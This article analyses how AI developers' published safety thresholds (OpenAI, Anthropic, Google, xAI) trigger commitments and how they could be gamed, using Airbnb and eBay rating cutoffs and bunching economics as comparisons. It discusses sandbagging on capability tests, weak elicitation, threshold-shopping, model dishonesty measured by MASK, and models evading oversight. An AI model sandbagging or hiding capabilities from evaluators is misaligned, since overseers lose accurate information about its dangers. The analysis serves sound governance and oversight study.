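# Published metric thresholds as triggers for AI safety commitments, and how they are gamed

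## Published thresholds and the commitments tied to them

A published metric threshold is a level of a metric that an organisation announces in advance, along with what it will do when that level is reached. Companies that build the most capable AI models have published such thresholds since September 2023. They promise to add safeguards, write a report or hold back a release when a model can do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Online marketplaces have used published cutoffs for about two decades, mainly to decide which sellers earn a public mark of quality, and economists have measured how sellers behave near a cutoff. In both settings, those being measured can often influence the result.

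Airbnb, the home-rental marketplace, reviews its hosts four times a year. It gives the title of Superhost to those who have an average guest rating of at least 4.8 out of 5 and meet its requirements on bookings, cancellations and replies to messages.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a comparable threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model has "High" capability if it can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release a model at this level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

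### The parts of a threshold

Both examples have the same parts. The *metric* is the quantity that someone measures. For Airbnb it is the average of guests' star ratings. For OpenAI it is how much a model helps a novice, which the company estimates with proxies such as test questions on laboratory troubleshooting. The *threshold* is the published level of the metric, or the published description of a capability, at which the publisher promises to act. It is 4.8 for the host and "meaningful" assistance for the model. Guests and Airbnb's software are together the *measurer* of a host, while OpenAI measures its own model. The *trigger* is the rule that ties crossing the threshold to a stated *action*, here the award of a title or a hold on release. The *audience* is the people who read the result and act on it. For Airbnb they are travellers choosing a flat, and for a safety threshold they are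 governments, customers, researchers and the developer's own staff.

Superhost is a *badge*, a public mark that a marketplace gives to sellers who meet its published cutoffs. OpenAI's document is a *safety framework*, in which a developer publishes which dangers it measures, at what levels it will act, and how.

The trigger needs its own name because a threshold can exist without a firm trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds and the protections that the whole industry should have in place when each is reached. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to those protections itself. Whether it follows its own published recommendations can depend on what its competitors do.

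The comparison between Airbnb hosts and AI models is weakest on who does the measuring. Airbnb collects ratings from guests, who gain nothing when a host wins a title, whereas an AI developer writes the threshold, designs most of the tests, runs them and judges the results. A host also wants to score above the line, while a developer in a hurry to release is better off below it. Finally, Airbnb has millions of hosts, but a leading developer releases only a handful of major models a year, so nobody can plot the distribution of models around a safety threshold as economists plot sellers around a rating cutoff.

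### Numbers, words, capabilities and risks

Checking a measurement against a numeric threshold is arithmetic. A rating of 4.79 misses a threshold of 4.8, though someone first has to choose which ratings count and over what period. A verbal threshold requires judgment at the final step, because a person has to read the evidence and decide whether it fits a phrase such as "meaningful assistance".

Some developers deliberately define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collected the wording of twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Microsoft's framework uses "qualitative capability thresholds" because, the company says, they "offer important flexibility" while the science of risk assessment is young. This is a fair reason, since a test score that looks alarming one year may turn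 out the next to be unrelated to any danger, and a company with a fixed numerical threshold would still have to follow it or be seen to break it.

OpenAI combines the two kinds. Every model that its framework covers goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group does not have to follow the scores. Its determination "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about the tests' reliability. The group may ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study with human participants. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, it may instead conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further,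 so low scores on the automated tests can end the inquiry without deeper testing.

Thresholds also differ in whether they concern capability or risk. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. This work is called *elicitation*, the use of effort, tools and prompting to bring out a model's best performance in a test. Because outsiders may later find better methods, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

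A risk limit applies to the risk that remains once safeguards are on. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, set such limits in its *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025 (xAI, 2025). One required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. A model that knows a lot about pathogens can meet that limit if it refuses the queries or a filter blocks them before it answers.

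What counts as cheating depends on whether a threshold applies to a model's answers or its capabilities. Training a model to refuse is an honest way to stay under a limit on answers, because the limit is meant to produce refusals. In a capability test, the same refusals would hide the capability the test is meant to detect.

Many frameworks add an *early warning threshold*, a lower level that triggers action before a model reaches the dangerous level. Without one, a developer that tests every few months could find that a model has already passed the dangerous level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds" meant to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

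### What the frameworks say now

The table gives shortened versions of the wording in force at four developers, except for xAI's numbers. Those come from August 2025, and xAI has issued newer editions since. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer and edition | Metric | Level | Action | Who decides that a model has reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential; a higher level covers novel weapons | Maintain or improve current protections (filters, access controls, security); for novel weapons, extend them to more uses | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
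| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Automation of research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, publish Risk Reports with outside review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025, "High" | Capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Significant increase in an existing route to severe harm | Security controls during development; safeguards before release | Safety Advisory Group determines; company leadership takes the final decision |
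| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025, "Critical" | The same three | A new route to severe harm, without precedent | Safeguards even during development; halt further development until OpenAI has specified them | As for "High" |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Capability in CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research | "Critical capability levels", such as enough help with cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Written safety case and review of remaining risk before release; recommended security level | "The appropriate governance function" |
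| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries; lies on the MASK test | Below 1 in 20; below 1 in 2 | Condition for deployment | xAI |

Of the three current documents, Anthropic's has moved furthest from a simple trigger. Anthropic asks developers above a threshold for "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but does not specify what evidence would make the argument strong. It has a plan for its own models and publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the report's assessment is adequate and what to do next. Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research,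 or when all competitors with such a model have strong protections and Anthropic does not. It would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. The doubling of AI progress in the table is one of the few numbers in any framework, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold around it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's wording is stricter at the highest risk level. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework again before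 any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. From that day it ran new monitoring on all Astra use that involved tools, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which estimates that such monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. This is a case of *precautionary activation*, in which a developer applies the safeguards tied to a threshold because it cannot rule out a crossing, even though it has not confirmed one. OpenAI confirmed the crossing on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which made Astra the first OpenAI model at the Critical level.

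Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its safety rules, which mostly dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching the critical levels defined in them. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning structured safety arguments before each large training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes a safety review at each stage from research to public release, with the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee keeping their existing roles. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework, so the April 2025 wording remains the public standard for a model that the company has already placed above its highest threshold.

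Google separates two questions that other frameworks tend to combine: whether a model has reached a critical level, and whether the risk is then acceptable. A model that reaches a critical level can still be released, but Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is tolerable, and an internal body must accept it. The framework does not name that body in the passages that assign it the decision. Google also recommends a security level for each critical capability, using a scale from the research institute RAND, but may instead judge that its existing security is adequate. The April 2026 edition added "tracked capability levels" for lesser dangers. One of them applies when a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

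Google can also change the alert thresholds. If a model reaches one and Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, its response may include "updating the alert threshold". A badly set threshold does need changing, but outsiders who are told only that it changed can't tell whether Google was correcting a mistake or getting rid of an inconvenient threshold.

All three companies also let their rivals' behaviour affect the response. Marketplace badges have no equivalent, and Airbnb does not lower its 4.8 rating threshold for a host because nearby hosts have bad reviews. Google counts the weak safeguards of comparable public models as a reason that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly, judge that overall risk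 does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors, must explicitly approve any argument based on rivals' behaviour that plays a major role in a decision.

### xAI's two numbers

xAI's limits are the nearest thing in AI safety to a rating cutoff. The 1-in-20 limit concerns restricted queries on biology and chemistry. The other uses MASK, a test that Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built to separate honesty from accuracy, since a model can be wrong without lying. The test asks a model a question neutrally to establish what it takes to be true, then puts it in a situation that rewards saying something else, and checks whether its statement contradicts its earlier answer. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of such cases.

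xAI's MASK threshold is clear, but its link to danger is weak. xAI offered it as its deployment criterion for loss of control, the risk that a model acts against the people who run it. A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The objection is strong, because lying under pressure in a conversation is at best distantly related to sabotage. Checking a model against a numeric threshold takes no judgment, so all the judgment goes into choosing the metric.

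A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model whose model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, above the limit. A later addition to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI did not directly acknowledge a breach. In the card, xAI argued that the result raised no serious concern because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, the company's main model, and few people would use a coding tool as a general assistant. Since xAI published the bad number, this was a broken commitment rather than a manipulated measurement. A numeric threshold works like a verbal one if the company that measures the result may also explain it away.

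The two limits may no longer bind xAI, so they are best cited as its limits of August 2025. xAI (2025) replaced the August document on 30 December with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and xAI (2026) put another edition into effect on 30 June. In the August introduction, xAI announced "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize", wording that committed it to little. The June edition opens with a more general description of an approach to policies for reducing risk. Between the December and June editions, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported the company's own tests of malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

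### What twelve frameworks have in common

METR's comparison covers the editions of twelve safety policies available in December 2025, including Anthropic's version 2.2, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and xAI's August document. For each element, it counts and lists the policies that contain it, so readers can see which companies left it out.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks without it |
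|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
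| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

The elements that all twelve companies include are the easiest to promise, such as a process for changing the document. Only seven commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities when they test it. Without that commitment a capability threshold means little, because a model tested with little effort will nearly always appear safe.

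*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, as the two companies that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Neither is among the seven that promise to fully elicit their models' capabilities. That omission would be serious for a capability benchmark, but it matters less for xAI's risk limits because they apply to a model with its safeguards on.

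A count of this kind shows whether a policy includes an element, but not how firm that element is. OpenAI's requirement to halt at Critical counts the same as a looser condition in another policy. The count also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic has since replaced the version METR counted with one that makes most pauses depend on competitors.

### What the Seoul commitments and California law require

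At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the developer reduced them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other measures, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty, so a company that never publishes a framework, or ignores the one it published, risks only its reputation.

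California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made part of this a legal duty from January 2026. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

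The legislature let each developer set the level of its own threshold. The law can punish a developer for departing from its published text, but a departure is harder to prove when the text is vague. An attorney general could have proved a departure from a 50 percent limit by citing a result of 71.9 percent. Proving that a model gave "meaningful" help when its developer had concluded otherwise would require competing expert testimony. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but it excuses those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

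OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, separately from its Preparedness Framework, to cover its duties in California and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to this document, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. It is unclear how far a court would hold either company to its better-known framework. xAI, by contrast, declared in December 2025 that its one framework complied with SB 53.

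The European code, which developers may sign as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, has stricter requirements for the form of a framework. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

### Few numbers, much judgment

*Gaming* means changing the measured value, or how someone measures it, without a matching change in what the metric stands for. For example, a host games the 4.8 cutoff by buying reviews, but not by improving the flat to earn better ones. When many sellers face a numeric cutoff, gaming may show up as *bunching*, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the threshold and a shortage just on the other side. Bunching alone does not prove gaming, since honest effort near the threshold can also produce it.

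Such a trace could appear in only a few places in safety thresholds. Apart from xAI's limits, the numbers in the four developers' thresholds are mostly in passages about automated research. One is Anthropic's doubling. Another, in OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both require an estimate of how fast progress was or would have been, so someone who wants a different result can dispute that baseline without changing the measurement. Google's equivalent describes AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no figure.

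Most gaming of safety thresholds, where it occurs, must therefore work through the judgments that the frameworks require. Testers decide how much effort to put into eliciting a model's capabilities. Weak elicitation may result from a short deadline or from *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a capability test by the model or its testers. OpenAI lists sandbagging by models as a danger to research, and its response is either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the true result. Developers also select tests, outside evaluators and sometimes the framework that applies. Choosing whichever available option gives the preferred result is *threshold-shopping*. After the tests, someone must interpret words such as "significantly" and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

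Even an honest committee would exercise discretion at each of these steps, so discretion by itself is no evidence of manipulation. It does make manipulation hard to detect, because an honest mistake, a defensible reading and a convenient one can all lead to the conclusion that the model did not reach the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty when it warns that "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may differ greatly from another's. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has since called for capability benchmarks that all developers would share. For now, each company interprets the wording of its own thresholds and decides whether they apply.

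## Why a published cutoff changes behaviour near it

An Airbnb host with an average rating of 4.79 gives guests nearly the same stay as one with 4.80, but only the host at 4.80 can become a Superhost. A slightly better rating affects eligibility for the title only if it takes the host across that cutoff. Economists call such a jump in reward a *notch*. Hosts who know the cutoff and can influence their own rating have a reason to do so if they are close enough to it.

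### A model of the step reward

Suppose a seller has a true quality q, on the same scale as the rating. The seller can raise the measured rating by m, for instance by buying reviews, at a cost of k·m²/2. A larger k makes this manipulation more expensive. The seller gains B if q + m reaches the cutoff c, and nothing otherwise. Doubling m quadruples the cost, which is plausible if a few fake reviews are easy to hide and many are not. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) uses the same quadratic cost to model people who adjust their data to a published decision rule.

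Sellers already at the cutoff have nothing to gain. A seller at a distance d = c − q below it has two sensible choices. Any manipulation smaller than d costs money and wins nothing, and anything beyond d costs more for the same prize, so the seller adds either nothing or exactly d. Adding d is worthwhile when B is at least k·d²/2, which means that the seller manipulates when

d ≤ √(2B/k).

This maximum distance is the seller's reach. In an invented example, the cutoff is 4.8, the title is worth $200 (B) and k is 40,000. Then 2B/k is 400/40,000, or 0.01, and the reach is its square root, 0.1.

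| True rating | Distance to 4.8 | Cost of closing the gap | Gain after cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.78 | 0.02 | $8 | $192 | Manipulates |
| 4.75 | 0.05 | $50 | $150 | Manipulates |
| 4.70 | 0.10 | $200 | $0 | Just worth it |
| 4.65 | 0.15 | $450 | −$250 | Does nothing |

If 1,000 sellers have true ratings between 4.7 and 4.8, all of them appear at 4.8 and leave the band below it empty, an effect called bunching. The distance sellers will climb to reach the cutoff grows with the square root of the title's value, so a title worth $800 would double that distance from 0.1 to 0.2. Real sellers can't set their ratings this exactly, because guests' scores vary by chance. A cautious seller aims a little above the cutoff, and some who try to reach it will miss.

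The same model applies in reverse to a developer who gains by staying below a threshold. Let q be the score an AI model would get with full elicitation, and let the developer subtract m from it. The distance is now q − c, and the formula for the reach is the same. On a 100-point test with a threshold of 50, a B of 200 and a k of 4, the reach is 10 points. Hiding the capability of an AI model that would score 57 costs 98, which is less than B, so it is worth doing. Reported scores would pile up just under 50, with a gap between 50 and 60.

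B is the developer's benefit from staying below the threshold. At OpenAI's Critical level, this includes avoiding a halt to development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" that level. A developer that follows this rule takes on part of the burden before its model reaches the threshold, so less is added at the threshold itself.

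Unlike a seller, who spends money to move the rating away from its true value, a developer spends money to find the true value, since good elicitation takes staff, computing power and time. A hurried test therefore gives a low score without anyone tampering with it. The deterrent to understatement is the risk that outsiders will find better methods, employees will object or a regulator will investigate. If those risks are small, k is close to zero and the reach becomes very long.

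### Improvement, manipulation, neglect and indifference

A seller can also reach the cutoff by getting better. Suppose real improvement costs three times as much as manipulation, so that k is 120,000 for improvement and 40,000 for manipulation. The cheapest way to close a gap is then to do some of each. A seller at 4.70 would improve by 0.025 and fake the other 0.075, which costs $150 instead of the $200 for manipulation alone. The title becomes worth pursuing for sellers up to about 0.115 below the cutoff. If manipulation became more expensive, sellers near the cutoff would shift towards improvement, but fewer would find the title worth pursuing.

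Someone who sees only the final ratings cannot work out this mixture, because an honest 4.80 looks the same as a faked one. *How Strategic Agents Respond* distinguishes improvement from gaming by whether changing the feature makes a person better qualified. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of college applicants who retake the SAT or enrol in easier classes to raise their grades. By this standard, enrolling in easier classes is gaming, but retaking the SAT could be either, depending on whether the student learned something between attempts. A developer can honestly stay under a biology threshold by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, provided the model actually ends up less capable.

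A reward can also do harm even when every measurement stays accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents feared that teachers would drop creative thinking, writing and speaking in favour of the basic skills on the test.

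In the model, the burden on the worker depends on total attention, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when some of the work can be measured well. The reward for a measured task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure. A fixed wage works only if people will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, which may be truer of teachers than of marketplace sellers. The article also mentions a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. She manipulated the measure, whereas a teacher who drops creative writing neglects part of her job, though her students' test scores may be genuine.

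When a reward comes all at once at a cutoff instead of rising steadily with each point, neglect of whatever isn't measured should be worst near the cutoff, where a small gain in the measured quantity earns the whole reward. In AI development, the neglected part would be any danger that has no threshold. Some evidence counts against a strong version of this prediction. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company continued to test for them.

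People whose number is far from a published cutoff have no reason to change it. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, gives the example of a job-training programme that accepts anyone earning 14 or less, in arbitrary units. Workers can lower their earnings by going part-time. If part-time work pays 80 percent of the full-time amount, workers who earn up to 14 full-time qualify anyway, and those who earn more than 17.5 would still earn too much part-time. Cutting hours affects eligibility only for workers between those figures, and they have reason to do it only if the training is worth more to them than the lost pay.

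A safety threshold should likewise have little effect on how a developer tests a model that is nowhere near it. The temptation to game the test arises when a model comes close, and fades once the model is so far above the threshold that nobody would believe a low score.

### How economists detect bunching

McCrary explains his test by comparing bunching at a cutoff to crowding in a waiting room. A doctor assigns heart patients at random to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug in one and a placebo in the other. If patients learn of the plan, the drug room becomes crowded.

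To measure the crowding, McCrary sorts cases into narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff. He then smooths the bin heights separately on each side, giving most weight to the bins nearest the cutoff, to estimate how densely cases are packed just below it (f₋) and just above it (f₊). The test statistic is ln f₊ − ln f₋, which is zero when there is no jump. He found no jump at the point where a Democrat wins in elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990. He did find strong evidence of a jump in House votes on bills, where members can trade favours and leaders tend to call votes they expect to win narrowly.

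Bunching is easier to interpret when a cutoff appears or disappears. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) uses the records of all personal income tax filers in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket applied its own rate to a person's whole income. If the rate rises from 5 to 6 percent at 500,000 rupees, for example, earning one rupee more adds about 5,000 rupees to the tax bill. Taxpayers want to be below the cutoff, just as most AI developers want to be below a metric threshold.

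Kleven and Waseem counted taxpayers in 100-rupee bins and fitted a smooth curve to the bins away from each notch to estimate what the distribution would have looked like without it. They found a large, sharp excess of taxpayers just below the notches and a shortage just above. The bunching disappeared when a 2008 reform removed the notches for wage earners, which is good evidence that the notches caused it.

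In the example, anyone earning between 500,000 and about 505,300 rupees would take home more money by earning exactly 500,000. Yet about 90 percent of wage earners in such ranges just above a notch, and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed, had not moved. People with less experience of filing were more likely to make this mistake. Bunching therefore understates how many people would respond if they all understood the rule. An AI developer that wrote its own threshold almost certainly knows about it.

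Among the wage earners who responded, Kleven and Waseem attribute about two-thirds of the change to real differences in earnings and the rest to reporting. They could separate the two because employers also reported wages, and a figure that someone else also reports is hard to falsify. Without a second source, bunching shows that people responded to a cutoff, but not whether they changed what they did or only what they reported.

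All this takes a lot of data. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, links the spread of the method to the growing availability of administrative records. McCrary's simulations used 50,000 cases, and he treated 1,000 as a small sample. His formula for the test's margin of error also gives a rough idea of how large a jump must be before it stands out from chance at the usual 5 percent level:

| Cases near the cutoff, on each side | Smallest jump that stands out |
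|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 times as many cases on one side |
| 77 | 2 times |
| 225 | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 | 1.2 times |

There are only a few dozen leading AI models, which is too few, and most of them were not close to any particular threshold. Their developers also use different tests, so the scores are not directly comparable. Even with ten comparable models on each side of a threshold, a jump would have to be nearly sevenfold to be detectable, and a formula meant for large samples is unreliable with so few models.

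A test that finds no jump at a cutoff may be too weak to detect one. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, reran 45 such tests using data from 36 publications. In over 44 percent of them, the data could not rule out a 50 percent jump. Even with plenty of data, the test can miss manipulation that runs in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers who fail some students to get them into summer school and pass an equal number to keep them out, which leaves the distribution smooth. For AI thresholds, investigators have to examine individual cases, for example by repeating an evaluation with better elicitation.

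### Goodhart's law at a cutoff

The principle behind these problems is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

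*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens. *Regressional* Goodhart can occur without any bad behaviour. Any imperfect measure mixes quality with luck, so those who pass are on average a little worse than they look. Suppose hosts' true ratings follow a bell curve around 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A host who measures exactly 4.80 then has an expected true rating of 4.78. In a safety test, the same kind of noise can put a dangerous model just below the threshold.

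*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because they contain more information. Training a model to write at length then produces longer answers that are no better. A host who copies the habits of top-rated hosts may make this mistake in good faith. *Adversarial* Goodhart is deliberate gaming of the measure, and it is the m in the model of the step reward. Both apply at a cutoff, and they differ mainly in intent, which cannot be determined from a score.

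The fourth variant, *extremal* Goodhart, applies less readily. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes it to "optimizing too hard", which pushes a system into a range where the measure and the goal no longer go together. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest case, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. A seller who only needs 4.8 has no reason to push the score that high, because exceeding the cutoff brings no further reward.

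Safety thresholds can still have an extremal problem, even if everyone involved is honest. A developer may set a threshold at a level that no model has reached, using tests that it has checked only on weaker models. The relation between score and danger in those models might not hold at the threshold.

### Where sellers and developers differ

| | Marketplace seller | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred side of the cutoff | Above | Usually below |
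| Who sets the cutoff | The marketplace | The developer |
| Who measures | Customers and the marketplace | Mostly the developer |
| Effect of making little effort | Misses the badge | Stays below the threshold |
| Number of cases | Thousands of sellers or more, reassessed repeatedly | A handful of developers and a few dozen models |
| Who bears the cost of a false result | Buyers and competing sellers | Potentially people who never use the model |

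Self-measurement probably matters most, because a developer that runs its own tests can influence the results without deceiving a separate evaluator. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A marketplace also benefits from repetition, because it can learn from thousands of past cases what purchased reviews look like and can correct a wrongly awarded badge at the next assessment. A developer may cross a given threshold only once, and a mistake then could affect a model already in public use. However, an AI model gets far more attention from journalists, researchers and employees than a holiday flat does.

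The first row in the table is the most doubtful, since a developer might want to cross a threshold for the prestige of announcing a highly capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that in 2025 several developers said that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out a crossing. A wish to stay below the threshold does not by itself explain those announcements, although caution and honesty would.

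If crossing the threshold brings prestige worth P, the gain from staying below it falls from B to B − P. In the example of the 100-point test, where B is 200, a P of 150 would cut the reach from 10 points to 5. If P were larger than B, the developer would want to exaggerate its score.

P usually seems to be the smaller of the two. A developer can demonstrate its model's abilities with ordinary tests of coding or mathematics, which trigger no safeguards. The ability to help novices make biological weapons attracts few customers, though skill in cybersecurity may attract some. Crossing the threshold can also be expensive, as the extra computing for OpenAI's monitoring of Astra suggests. Once a developer has built the safeguards, later models can cross the same threshold at little extra cost, so the incentive to stay below is strongest before the first crossing.

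## Rating cutoffs in online marketplaces

Online marketplaces provide evidence about cutoffs that AI development cannot, because they apply the same rule to thousands of sellers and sometimes change it. Economists can then compare how sellers behaved before and after the change.

### How platforms build their cutoffs

eBay, where businesses and private individuals sell goods online, awards a badge called Top Rated Seller. On its British and Irish sites, eBay requires a business account at least 90 days old, with 100 transactions and £1,000 in sales to British and Irish buyers over the past year. The remaining limits, in eBay's *Global seller performance policy*, count failures instead of averaging stars. The failures are late deliveries, disputes that the seller does not resolve, and "defects", such as cancelling a sale. The buyer's address determines which of four regional programmes a sale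 counts towards, so a seller can be Top Rated in Britain but not in the United States. Every seller must also meet a looser minimum standard, and eBay may charge higher fees to those who don't.

Airbnb's *What's required to be a Superhost* lists a 4.8 rating among its conditions. To average 4.8, a host needs 19 five-star reviews to offset a single one-star review, because (1 + 19 × 5)/20 = 4.8. A host must also cancel less than 1 percent of bookings. Airbnb explains that hosts with fewer than 100 reservations a year therefore can't cancel any.

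Some platforms use a cutoff to remove people. The food-delivery company DoorDash requires its couriers to keep a customer rating of at least 4.2 and complete at least 90 percent of the orders they accept (*Dasher Ratings Explained*). A courier who falls below either number may lose access to the platform (*Deactivation Policy*). Uber (2023) told officials in Minnesota that drivers in Minneapolis and St Paul needed a rating of at least 4.5, its lowest threshold in the country.

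| Rule | Main cutoffs | Record that counts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay, Top Rated Seller | Defects in at most 0.5% of transactions, from at most 3 buyers; at most 2 unresolved cases (or 0.3%); at most 5 late deliveries (or 3% or 5%, depending on the region) | Recent sales | Badge |
| eBay, minimum standard | Defects in at most 2% of transactions; at most 2 unresolved cases or 0.3%, whichever is higher | Recent sales | Possible extra fees |
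| Airbnb, Superhost | Rating of 4.8; 90% response rate; under 1% cancellations; 10 reservations, or 3 totalling 100 nights | Past 12 months, checked every quarter | Badge and more visibility |
| DoorDash | Rating of 4.2; 90% completion | Last 100 ratings; last 100 accepted orders | Possible removal |
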